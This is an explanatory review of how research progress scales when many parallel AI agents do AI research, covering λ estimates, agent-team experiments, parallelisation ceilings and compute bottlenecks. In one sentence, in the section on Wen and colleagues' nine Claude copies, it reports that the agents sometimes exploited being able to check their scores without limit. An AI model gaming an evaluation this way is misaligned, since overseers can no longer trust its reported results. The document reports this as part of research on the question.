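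Suppose solving a problem takes an insight that any one researcher has a 10 per cent chance of having. If twenty researchers think independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them has it. The chance is still 10 per cent for twenty copies of an AI model that think identically. Real copies fall in between, because models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary.

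Repeated sampling can run out of new ideas quickly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct after removing any that closely resembled an earlier one. Growth with a constant exponent of 0.64 would give the same total, but the number of distinct ideas levelled off, so the exponent was close to zero by the end. This experiment separates duplication from rising difficulty because the model only had to propose ideas, not make them work. It doesn't measure λ, since the 200 distinct ideas could differ greatly in value.

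Newer models repeat themselves too. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked models to form research directions by combining three building blocks from a list. Claude included sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of AI models, in 43 per cent of its samples, and Gemini did so in 26 per cent. Two separate samples from Claude would therefore both include that tool about 18 per cent of the time. A sampling method designed to widen the choices reduced the most common building block's share to 7 per cent of samples. Choosing at random gave the most variety, but variety is only useful if the combinations are worth pursuing.

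People seem to repeat each other less than AIs do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five datasets of ideas, such as business proposals and new uses for everyday objects, and found that AI-generated ideas were more alike than human ones in all five, though the gap ranged from small to very large. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date. But *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) still describes ideas from separate AI sessions as less diverse than ideas from separate people.

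Giving copies of a model different instructions should make them repeat each other less, since *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found little overlap between the ideas a model produced under different prompting strategies. The paper also warned that greater diversity can come from accepting worse ideas.

Trammell calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation but doesn't expect it to last. Neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Developers could fine-tune copies on different material, or let each one keep learning from its own work, until a group of AI researchers was more diverse than a human group of the same size. But copies with different training would be harder to coordinate, because they would no longer start from the same knowledge.

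### Fifty times as fast or fifty times as many?

AI researchers may also think much faster than people, and speed affects progress differently from numbers. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast does 50 weeks of thinking in a week, and each thought can build on the one before. If v is thinking speed and N is the number of researchers, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = α × v × N^λ × A^(−β)

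when thinking is all that limits progress. Fifty times the speed then makes progress 50 times faster. With a λ of 0.4, the value that the growth model GATE assumes for software, 50 times as many researchers make it only about five times faster. A laboratory would need nearly 18,000 times as many researchers to match the effect of the extra speed.

Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* separates the effect of researchers' speed from the effect of their number by comparing three imaginary companies that can use the same total amount of computation.

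| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so if that guess is right, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt estimates that it would be about twenty times faster.

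The larger workforce explains only a small part of that estimate. Greenblatt uses a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each increase speeds up research roughly threefold. The rest has to come from greater speed and ability. Together these could contribute much more than that, but AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for experiments than NormalCorp. The argument also assumes that developers have overcome the lack of diversity between copies. The 50-fold speed advantage includes working around the clock and coordinating better, as well as thinking faster.

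In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a machine-learning problem and scored their solutions from 0 to 100. Agents working alone averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing notes for six hours, at the same cost as one agent for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points. According to the idea production function, one researcher should achieve at least as much in twelve hours as two achieve in six. Since the pairs found further improvements, the problem hadn't simply become too hard. The lone agents had probably got stuck on one approach.

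Clearing an agent's working history sometimes helps when its progress stalls. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), progress flattened even in teams that shared findings, and 30 more proposals per agent improved one team's result by only 1.4 per cent. On one task, a team whose agents periodically restarted with a cleared history finished 15 per cent ahead of agents working separately. If developers can't prevent agents from getting stuck, AI researchers that think 50 times as fast will make less than 50 times as much progress.

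### What an experiment has to measure

Researchers can add agents to a task and watch how the results improve, but many such experiments confuse λ with β, the difficulty exponent. Suppose N agents raise the technology level from A₀ to A₁. Solving the idea production function for the time this takes gives

time needed = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (α × β × N^λ)

Doubling the number of agents divides the time needed to reach a given result by 2^λ, whatever the value of β. An experimenter can therefore estimate λ by timing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result.

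Most experiments instead give every group the same deadline and compare the results. If the groups improve a lot on their starting point, the technology level at the deadline is roughly proportional to N^(λ/β). If λ is 1 and β is 2, a hundred times as many agents would reach any given result in a hundredth of the time, but their technology level at the deadline would be only ten times as high. An experimenter who overlooked β would conclude that λ was 0.5. Scores out of 100 distort this estimate further, because gains have to shrink near the top.

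### Groups timed on the same work

*Agensh* (2026) had groups of agents rebuild existing software and tracked how many of the original program's tests the new version passed. On the document converter pandoc, 8 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by the 60-minute checkpoint and 128 agents by the 30-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.4. But the timing is rough. If the checkpoints were half an hour apart, the true speed-up could have been anywhere from twofold (a λ of 0.25) to much more than threefold.

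The Avalon-M1 results give a similar figure. Across 12 benchmarks, groups matched the average score of a single agent that produced the same amount of text, and took about a third as long. For a full group of nine agents, a threefold speed-up means a λ of 0.5. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the agents' work rather than measuring them with a clock.

Neither test required much original research. Rebuilding pandoc means matching a program that already exists, and groups may divide work better when there are many possible approaches. Zarov and colleagues found that the amount of code a group wrote grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.66 in open-ended tasks, compared with 0.31 in tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. Both exponents may be too low, because the number of specialists leaves out the lead agent. Even if code grew in proportion to the size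 of the whole group, this method would give an exponent of about 0.73. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress.

Some work has to wait for other work, which slows down any group. According to Amdahl's law, if a share p of a job can be divided, N workers finish it 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times faster than one. Five workers are 3.6 times faster when p is 0.9 but only 1.2 times faster when p is 0.2. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents on jobs with different values of p, such as writing a mathematics library. Larger teams generally helped most when more of the job could be divided, in line with the law, though the results varied between models. The experimenters assigned the tasks in advance, so the test didn't cover deciding who should do what. When one step depends on the result of another, the only advantage AI researchers would have over people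 is that they might finish each step sooner.

*AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents run experiments, had the same problem when training a small language model. It ran each experiment 1.52 times faster with two graphics processors and 2.18 times faster with four. The speed-up was smaller than the increase in hardware because the agents still took as long to think about each experiment. These figures measure how quickly the system gets through experiments, not how quickly it makes discoveries, so they aren't estimates of λ.

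### Groups working to a deadline

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of ways to organise agents. They gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up software for graphics chips to writing computer-checked proofs, and recorded each group's best result. When the agents worked alone, adding more soon helped less and less. The best of 50 agents achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that the best of 100 did.

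A simple statistical model explains much of this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N separate attempts averages roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The best of 10 attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, even if all the researchers think independently. The gains are smaller if the researchers are similar. If blind spots shared by all copies of an AI accounted for three-quarters of the variance in their results, the standard deviation among copies would fall by half, and the best of 100 copies would be only about as good as the best of six independent researchers.

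Agents scored considerably higher when they shared findings. They worked in teams of ten and posted notes on a forum, with no manager or assigned roles. On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team did better than the best of ten agents working alone. The table compares teams with lone agents on five tasks.

| Task | Average team of ten, relative to an average lone agent | Best of ten teams, relative to the best of 100 lone agents |
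|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | 6.6 times | 188% higher |
| Chip software (KDA) | 1.8 times | 40% higher |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 1.5 times | 17% higher |
| Choosing data to learn from | 1.2 times | 2% lower |
| Chip software (Kimi-Linear) | 1.8 times | 8% lower |

On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried larger teams, the score fell when a team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten separate teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. Rising difficulty can make extra agents less useful, but it can't make the result worse, so the fall suggests a problem with how the agents worked together. Agents copied each other quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on a good result, but it can lead a large team to settle on one approach too early.

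The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs for each size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped. If the results hold up, a laboratory could avoid the fall by dividing its copies into separate groups, much as human researchers already work in competing laboratories.

How agents share work can matter as much as how many there are. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, results got worse on three tasks because agents had to wait for the manager and couldn't learn directly from each other. But having a leader does not always make results worse. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) combined guidance from a lead agent with shared findings and specialised roles for the other agents. The resulting chip software had 2 to 28 per cent less delay than software from agents working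 independently, and 1 to 34 per cent less than software from agents that shared findings without specialised roles.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) found that identical agents could do well without roles or a leader. Coordination slowed them down at first, but after that the average team member was as efficient as the best agent working alone. Short experiments may therefore understate what larger groups can do.

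Other experiments with deadlines also found diminishing returns:

- In *Agensh*, one agent passed 34 per cent of pandoc's tests in six hours, 128 agents passed 51 per cent and 1,024 agents passed 55 per cent.
- In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four agents working in parallel beat one by 21 per cent on an optimisation problem, but had no advantage at improving the training of a small language model.
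- Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but by less and less, as Zarov and colleagues report.

In each case, the gain may fade partly because the remaining work is harder. *AIRA_2* (2026) helps separate this effect from the limits of dividing work, because it varied both the number of research agents, from one to eight, and the time they had, up to 72 hours. It fitted an equation in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of time. The equation can be used to calculate how many hours extra agents save in reaching a given score, which is the comparison needed to estimate λ. But it assumes diminishing returns to both agents and time, so the fit is not independent evidence that returns diminish.

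Some laboratories have used much larger groups without measuring what the extra agents added. Zarov and colleagues describe how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with around 10,000 agents running at once. Human researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and passed insights between the groups. OpenAI did not try a single agent, so we can't tell from the result whether 10,000 agents were much better than 1,000. Even 16 agents can duplicate each other's work. When Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, they used a task list to avoid overlap but still worked on the same bug.

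### Giving each copy its own direction

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic tested a way to make AI researchers' ideas less similar. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The copies ran their own experiments and shared their findings and code. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers.

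In one version, all nine copies started with the same instructions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own outputs. In another, each copy started with a different, loosely described research direction. The group kept exploring a wider range of ideas, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

Both versions used nine agents, so the experiment can't give a value for λ. They also worked on the same problem, so the different results must come from how the agents divided the work, or from the directions themselves being useful hints. Dividing the work by asking Claude for a long list of specific ideas in advance performed much worse. Many of those ideas failed in practice, and they were again concentrated in a few areas.

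The nine agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in five days, using 800 combined hours of work. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 23 per cent. The groups differed in size, and the agents could check their scores as often as they liked and sometimes exploited this, so the results can't be used to compare how well people and AI divide work. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on a much larger Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

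### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and it would be a good way to test λ directly. In one version, competitors try to use the fewest training steps and can change only things like the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI systems, Codex and Claude Code, did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The experiment didn't vary the number of agents, so it didn't measure how much faster a larger group would have been.

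Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger study with 153 attempts by 18 models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 needed 3,010 steps after one day of research and 2,726 after nearly nine days. The model kept finding improvements for much longer than the agents whose scores barely rose between six and twelve hours, which suggests that stronger models may make better use of extra thinking time. But each attempt measures progress over time with a fixed number of researchers.

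Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, another system for improving small language models, also used a single agent. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy wants the next version to have many agents collaborating and trying different experiments in parallel.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem like the speedrun and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. The period would have to be short, or the larger groups would reach harder improvements sooner and λ would look too low. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same number of steps would avoid this. If one agent took eight days to reach 2,900 steps and ten agents took two, λ would be 0.6. Repeating the test with a mix of models in each group, or with a better way of sharing results, would show how much of the loss comes from agents having similar ideas and how much from poor coordination.

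## Is there a limit to how many researchers can work at once?

There is probably a limit at any given time, because some research steps have to wait for the results of others. Nobody has measured how high the limit is for AI researchers, or how quickly better tools could raise it. The idea production function has no such limit. If λ, the parallelisation exponent, is constant, each doubling of research effort raises the speed of progress by the same percentage, so a large enough workforce could achieve any speed.

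Economists had little reason to worry about this limit while researchers were human, because research effort grew slowly. US research effort took about seven decades to grow 23-fold, and Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked the standard models only against growth of a few per cent a year. AI could multiply research effort by thousands or millions within a few years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the standard equation is likely to be misleading so far outside the range economists have observed, partly because researchers can do only some of their work in parallel.

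### The robot factory

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that a company can at least double its output of robots by doubling everything it uses to make them, because it can build a second factory identical to the first. Doubling everything it uses for research may not double its progress, because if both teams design the same robot, the second blueprint is nearly worthless. Extra researchers speed up progress only if the company can give them different useful tasks, have them work at the same time and then combine the results.

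Trammell then imagines engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. They have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools.

The idea production function implies that enough engineers could finish a year-long project in ten minutes. Suppose ten engineers would need a year, and λ is 0.75. Ten minutes is about 1/53,000 of a year, and two million times as many engineers would work 53,000 times faster, so twenty million engineers would finish in ten minutes. Choosing a lower λ doesn't solve the problem, because the number of engineers needed is still finite. At 0.4, it would be about 600 billion times the original ten.

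Even in AI research, no laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, so researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each stored as a single bit, which could have 2^(10 trillion) different settings. With today's technology, a device that only stored all these settings would have to be far larger than the observable universe.

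### A λ that shrinks as effort grows

One way to change the equation is to let λ fall as more researchers join, as it does in the alternative model that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe in the notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In that model, growth rises with the logarithm of research effort. If S is effort relative to today's level, productivity growth starts at 1.5 per cent a year and λ starts at 0.75, the equation is

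growth rate of A = 1.5% × (1 + 0.75 × ln S)

Multiplying effort by ten million makes ln S about 16.1, so growth rises about 13-fold, to 19.6 per cent a year. A constant λ of 0.75 gives almost the same response to the first few extra researchers, but the two soon diverge. The last column of the table adds a fixed ceiling, so researchers beyond 100 times today's number contribute nothing.

| Research effort, relative to today | Speed with λ constant at 0.75 | Speed with the logarithm | Speed with a ceiling at 100 times today's effort |
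|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 7.9 times | 32 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times | 32 times |

In the logarithmic version, each tenfold increase in effort adds 2.6 percentage points to annual growth. Growth has no ceiling, but making progress 100 times faster would take about 10^57 times today's effort. Once effort has grown 100-fold, a further 1 per cent increase in effort speeds up progress by only about 0.17 per cent, so λ has in effect fallen from 0.75 to 0.17. At ten million times today's effort, λ is 0.06.

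A shrinking λ can also stop AI progress from accelerating. When better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, progress accelerates only while λ is larger than β, the difficulty exponent. If β is 0.5 and λ stays at 0.75, progress accelerates indefinitely. In the logarithmic version, λ falls to 0.5 just before A first doubles, so progress peaks at about 7 per cent above its starting speed and then slows.

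These results are sensitive to the shape of the curve, and MacAskill and Moorhouse did not estimate the logarithm but offer it as an alternative assumption. The logarithm also doesn't account for new tools. A job that engineers cannot divide today might be easy to divide once they have better software for testing designs.

### A ceiling that can rise

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the source of the robot-factory example, Trammell adds such tools to the model. Parallelisation technology means anything that lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine work. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the production line. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents, such as Anthropic's software, would also count.

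In this model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs themselves or the parallelisation technology needed to use them. Let P be the largest research effort that today's tools can put to use at once. The idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = α × min(S, P)^λ × A^(−β)

where min(S, P) means the smaller of the two. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and tools for coordinating 5,000, hiring more researchers speeds up progress and buying better coordination tools does not. If it has 10,000 researchers and the same tools, the reverse is true.

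Once AI does all the research, S can grow very quickly, so the outcome depends on how quickly P grows. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- **No effect.** Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The ceiling never holds progress back, and the usual condition for acceleration applies.
- **A slower explosion.** It improves more slowly than research effort, but fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.
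- **No explosion.** It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

The boundaries between these cases are easy to calculate in a simplified version with a fixed stock of chips. Let research effort be proportional to A, as before, and let the ceiling be proportional to A^θ. While the ceiling is the scarcer of the two,

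growth rate of A = constant × A^(λθ − β)

Progress accelerates if λθ > β, or equivalently if θ > 1/r, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. The table uses λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.5 and progress accelerates if θ is above two-thirds. The table also assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months in every row, and that the ceiling already limits progress at the start in all but the top row.

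| Rise in the ceiling each time A doubles | Outcome | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | No effect | 10 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |
| 74% | Slower explosion | 11 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 59% | No explosion, steady growth | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 41% | Progress slows down | 13 months | 26 months | 15 years |

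Historical estimates of r are still useful in this model, but they are less conclusive. A fixed stock of chips can sustain acceleration only if r is above one and the ceiling also rises fast enough. For the three subfields of AI with estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, the ceiling would have to rise by more than 78 per cent per doubling of A if r is 1.2, and by more than 44 per cent if r is 1.9.

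Economists can learn very little about θ from past growth. Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually kept up with research effort, so the main constraint has been a shortage of researchers. If so, the ceiling has seldom affected the data, and economists could have fitted the standard equation well without noticing the ceiling.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Coordination and serial depth limit how many researchers can usefully work at once in AI research. Coordination matters because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and fit those results together. Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A training run has serial depth because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. With more chips, a laboratory can carry out more runs at the same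 time, but it needs technical advances, such as faster chips, to complete each run's sequence of steps sooner.

Suppose a round of work on an algorithm takes five days of thinking and two days of running an experiment, and researchers can't plan the next round until they have the result. AI researchers who think 50 times as fast would do the thinking in about two and a half hours, but the round would still take 2.1 days, so they would progress only about 3.3 times faster. Adding more researchers would let the laboratory test more variations in each round, and so find better ones, but the experiment would still take two days.

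The same arithmetic applies to science as a whole. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) uses Amdahl's law to calculate that if AI did 40 per cent of scientific work 90 times faster, science would be 1.65 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. The limit comes from the 60 per cent of the work that AI doesn't speed up, and it would rise if AI learned to do some of that work.

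In AI research, the longest such step is usually training a new model. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a full training run, a workforce of any size could complete only about four rounds a year. Laboratories can reduce the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

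Some improvements take far less time because they need no new training. For example, an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an agent that only redesigned its own scaffold would be very unlikely to keep accelerating, because the model itself would stay the same. Larger gains may therefore depend on slower rounds of improvement.

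According to the paper, every kind of improvement probably has some minimum time per round. Progress first speeds up as AI takes over from human researchers and the rounds get shorter. As the rounds approach their minimum length, growth settles at a constant rate set by machines rather than people. Growth ends when the technology reaches its absolute limits. Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within ten years. With it, acceleration stops after a little over nine years, but A still doubles every month from then on, a 4,096-fold increase each year.

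How much work has to happen in sequence depends on the problem. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a Manhattan Project-style effort could build human-level AI, argues that money speeds up research most when there are several promising approaches to try at once. Extra money helps much less when researchers have to solve one sub-problem before starting the next, or wait for slow physical tests. A laboratory can therefore use more researchers at once when it has many separate leads than when everything depends on one unproven idea.

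### Would switching to AI researchers raise the ceiling?

Trammell suggests that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large, one-time increase in how many researchers can work together productively, because copies of an AI may be much easier to coordinate than people.

Suppose tools for human researchers can use at most ten times today's research effort, and switching to AI raises that limit to 1,000 times. With λ at 0.75, the largest possible immediate speed-up rises from 5.6-fold to 178-fold. A laboratory that then increased its effort ten-million-fold would still progress only 178 times faster at first, because it could not use any effort beyond the 1,000-fold limit.

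After the jump, the outcome again depends on θ. In the no-explosion case, a ceiling 100 times higher makes growth 32 times faster, and growth then stays at that rate. To raise it further, researchers have to keep improving parallelisation technology, which is a research problem with its own serial steps and coordination costs.

Coordination might become much easier if developers learned to let AI agents exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages. The agents could then, in principle, share complicated ideas almost at once. The main remaining limit would be serial depth, since even perfectly coordinated researchers would have to wait for an experiment to finish.

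### Would the ceiling matter in practice?

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. The model's practical importance depends mostly on how far the ceiling is above current research effort.

If the ceiling is far above current research effort, AI progress could speed up a great deal before effort reaches it. In the bottom row of the previous table, the ceiling rises by 41 per cent per doubling of A. If that ceiling started at 100 times current effort, effort would catch up only after A had risen 10,000-fold, when progress would be ten times faster than at the start. Progress would then slow down. If the ceiling started at ten times current effort, effort would catch up after A had risen 100-fold, when progress would be about three times faster.

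That calculation assumes research effort grows smoothly from its current level. Full automation could instead bring a sudden jump, from the thousands of researchers at leading companies to the equivalent of millions. A thousandfold jump would take effort past a ceiling at 100 times its current level. Progress would immediately become 32 times faster, instead of 178 times faster as in the standard forecast.

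Naam is more pessimistic in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, citing experiments in which the gains from extra agents on hard problems shrank quickly and sometimes seemed close to levelling off. Naam accepts that the experimental evidence is limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change this conclusion.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of the software feedback loop, has criticised Trammell's model. Part of the debate is whether the model is suitable for predicting timelines (when AI will reach a given level of ability) as well as takeoff (how fast AI improves after automating research). The model seems better suited to takeoff. Until AI does most of the research, effort grows relatively slowly, and the ceiling may not affect progress at all. The ceiling is more likely to matter once the number of AI researchers starts to grow much faster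 than laboratories can learn to coordinate them.

There is less disagreement about extreme cases. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, accept that the standard equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research. The equations imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. But the equations could still be accurate for a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in effort, so their failure at infinity does not show where the limit is.

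The ceiling also applies only to how much research effort a laboratory can use at once. AI researchers could speed up progress in other ways, such as by getting better at judging which experiments are worth running. This could reduce the number of rounds a project needs, which adding researchers of the same ability might not do. If each round took two weeks and a team needed five rounds instead of ten to find an improvement, it would finish in ten weeks instead of twenty without adding anyone.

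The limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once doesn't apply to ordinary production. If robots could build more robots and factories, a country could keep expanding its output by copying what it already had, even if research had stopped speeding up. Economic growth could therefore be very fast while this limit held back technological progress.

### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell's proposed experiment, in which ever larger groups of AI agents work on a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun, could also show at what point extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Suppose one agent takes 100 hours to reach a given result. If λ is constant at 0.5, 100 agents take ten hours and 10,000 agents take one hour. If λ is 0.5 only up to a ceiling of 100 agents, beyond which more agents don't help, 10,000 agents also take ten hours. An experiment with at most 100 agents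 would give the same results in both cases, so it could estimate λ correctly and still miss the ceiling.

The three cases differ in how fast the ceiling rises, so measuring it once would not show which one applies to AI research. Trammell therefore also wants to know how the ceiling moves as developers invest in better scaffolds and coordination tools. If a year of such work let twice as many agents work together productively while algorithmic efficiency also doubled, the ceiling would be keeping pace with research effort. If the increase in agents were only 20 per cent, the ceiling would be rising too slowly for progress to keep accelerating at any published estimate of r for AI.

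Another test in Trammell's paper uses improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT training. Researchers could check whether each one works without the others. If two changes each save 10 per cent of the training time on their own and 19 per cent together, different teams could have found them at the same time. But if the second change saves nothing without the first, people probably had to find them in order.

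The longest chain of dependent improvements would then show how much faster a larger workforce could have gone. Suppose competitors made 20 improvements, each taking a month to find. If the longest chain contained four, enough teams working in parallel could have made all 20 in four months instead of 20. If each improvement depended on the one before, extra teams could have saved time only by finding each improvement faster.

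This method could overstate how much people could have done in parallel, because two improvements may work independently even though somebody thought of the second only after seeing the first succeed. It could also understate it, because a researcher who tried two changes together might have discovered that they help only in combination. The speedrun also uses a small model that trains quickly, so even a reliable result might not apply to leading models, where each step in the chain could take months.

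## Does scarce computing power or equipment lower the returns to adding AI researchers?

Scarce computing power or equipment probably lowers the returns to adding AI researchers, but nobody knows by how much. Some estimates imply that extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of experiments, while others imply that extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

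The historical record offers little evidence on this because the number of human researchers and the amount of equipment they used grew together. A company that hired more scientists usually bought more instruments and computers too. But the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold while the number of laboratories, or of chips for running experiments, stays the same.

### A missing input that looks like crowding

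Bloom and colleagues' spending measure counts money for equipment as if it had paid for people. To separate the two, let C be the amount of thinking that researchers do and K the equipment they use. In AI research, K is the computing power for experiments. In the simplest version, effective research effort is

S = C^(1−ε) × K^ε

where ε is equipment's share of research input. The idea production function then becomes

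growth rate of A = α × C^(λ(1−ε)) × K^(λε) × A^(−β)

Suppose λ, the parallelisation exponent, is 0.75 and ε is 0.3. Ten times as many researchers with ten times as much equipment would make progress 5.6 times as fast. If the amount of equipment stayed the same, they would make progress only 3.3 times as fast.

In the second case λ is still 0.75, but an economist who counted only the researchers would estimate it at about 0.53, because the extra loss comes from equipment, which the economist left out. Buying more equipment would recover that loss, but it would not stop researchers from duplicating each other's work or shorten experiments that must run in sequence.

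### How easily can thinking replace equipment?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to equipment, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more thinking per unit of equipment.

When σ is above one, economists call the inputs substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of equipment. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of equipment eventually stops extra thinking from helping. The equation above is the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is exactly one. Extra thinking always helps in this case, but by less than if equipment grew too.

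A more general equation covers all three cases:

S = (ε × K^ρ + (1−ε) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much effective research effort rises when thinking increases and equipment stays fixed. It sets ε at 0.3 and measures both inputs relative to their starting levels.

| σ | Relationship | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 6.3 times | 503 times | No limit |
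| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 5.0 times | 126 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0 | Perfect complements | No change | No change | No change |

Even when thinking and equipment are complements, the limit can be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which means a σ of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The equation gives 32-fold if thinking and computing power start with equal weight.

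A large speed-up is different from self-sustaining acceleration, which has stricter requirements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. In terms of r, the returns to research:

- If thinking and computing power are substitutes, progress accelerates when r is above one, the same condition as before.
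- In the Cobb-Douglas case, it accelerates when (1−ε) × r is above one.
- If they are complements, it accelerates only when β, the difficulty exponent, is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to make progress accelerate.

### Evidence from four AI companies

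To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not all four companies existed throughout the period, so the dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared research computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. If a 1 per cent rise in that relative price goes with a 2 per cent rise in computing power per employee, σ is 2. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of it per employee.

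This method gave a σ of 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes. But a laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, because a technique that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs as the input. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make thinking and experiments perfect complements.

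The same purchases can support both conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price of computation halves while wages stay the same, and a laboratory responds by using five times as much computation per employee. That ratio has changed proportionally more than the price, and σ is about 2.3.

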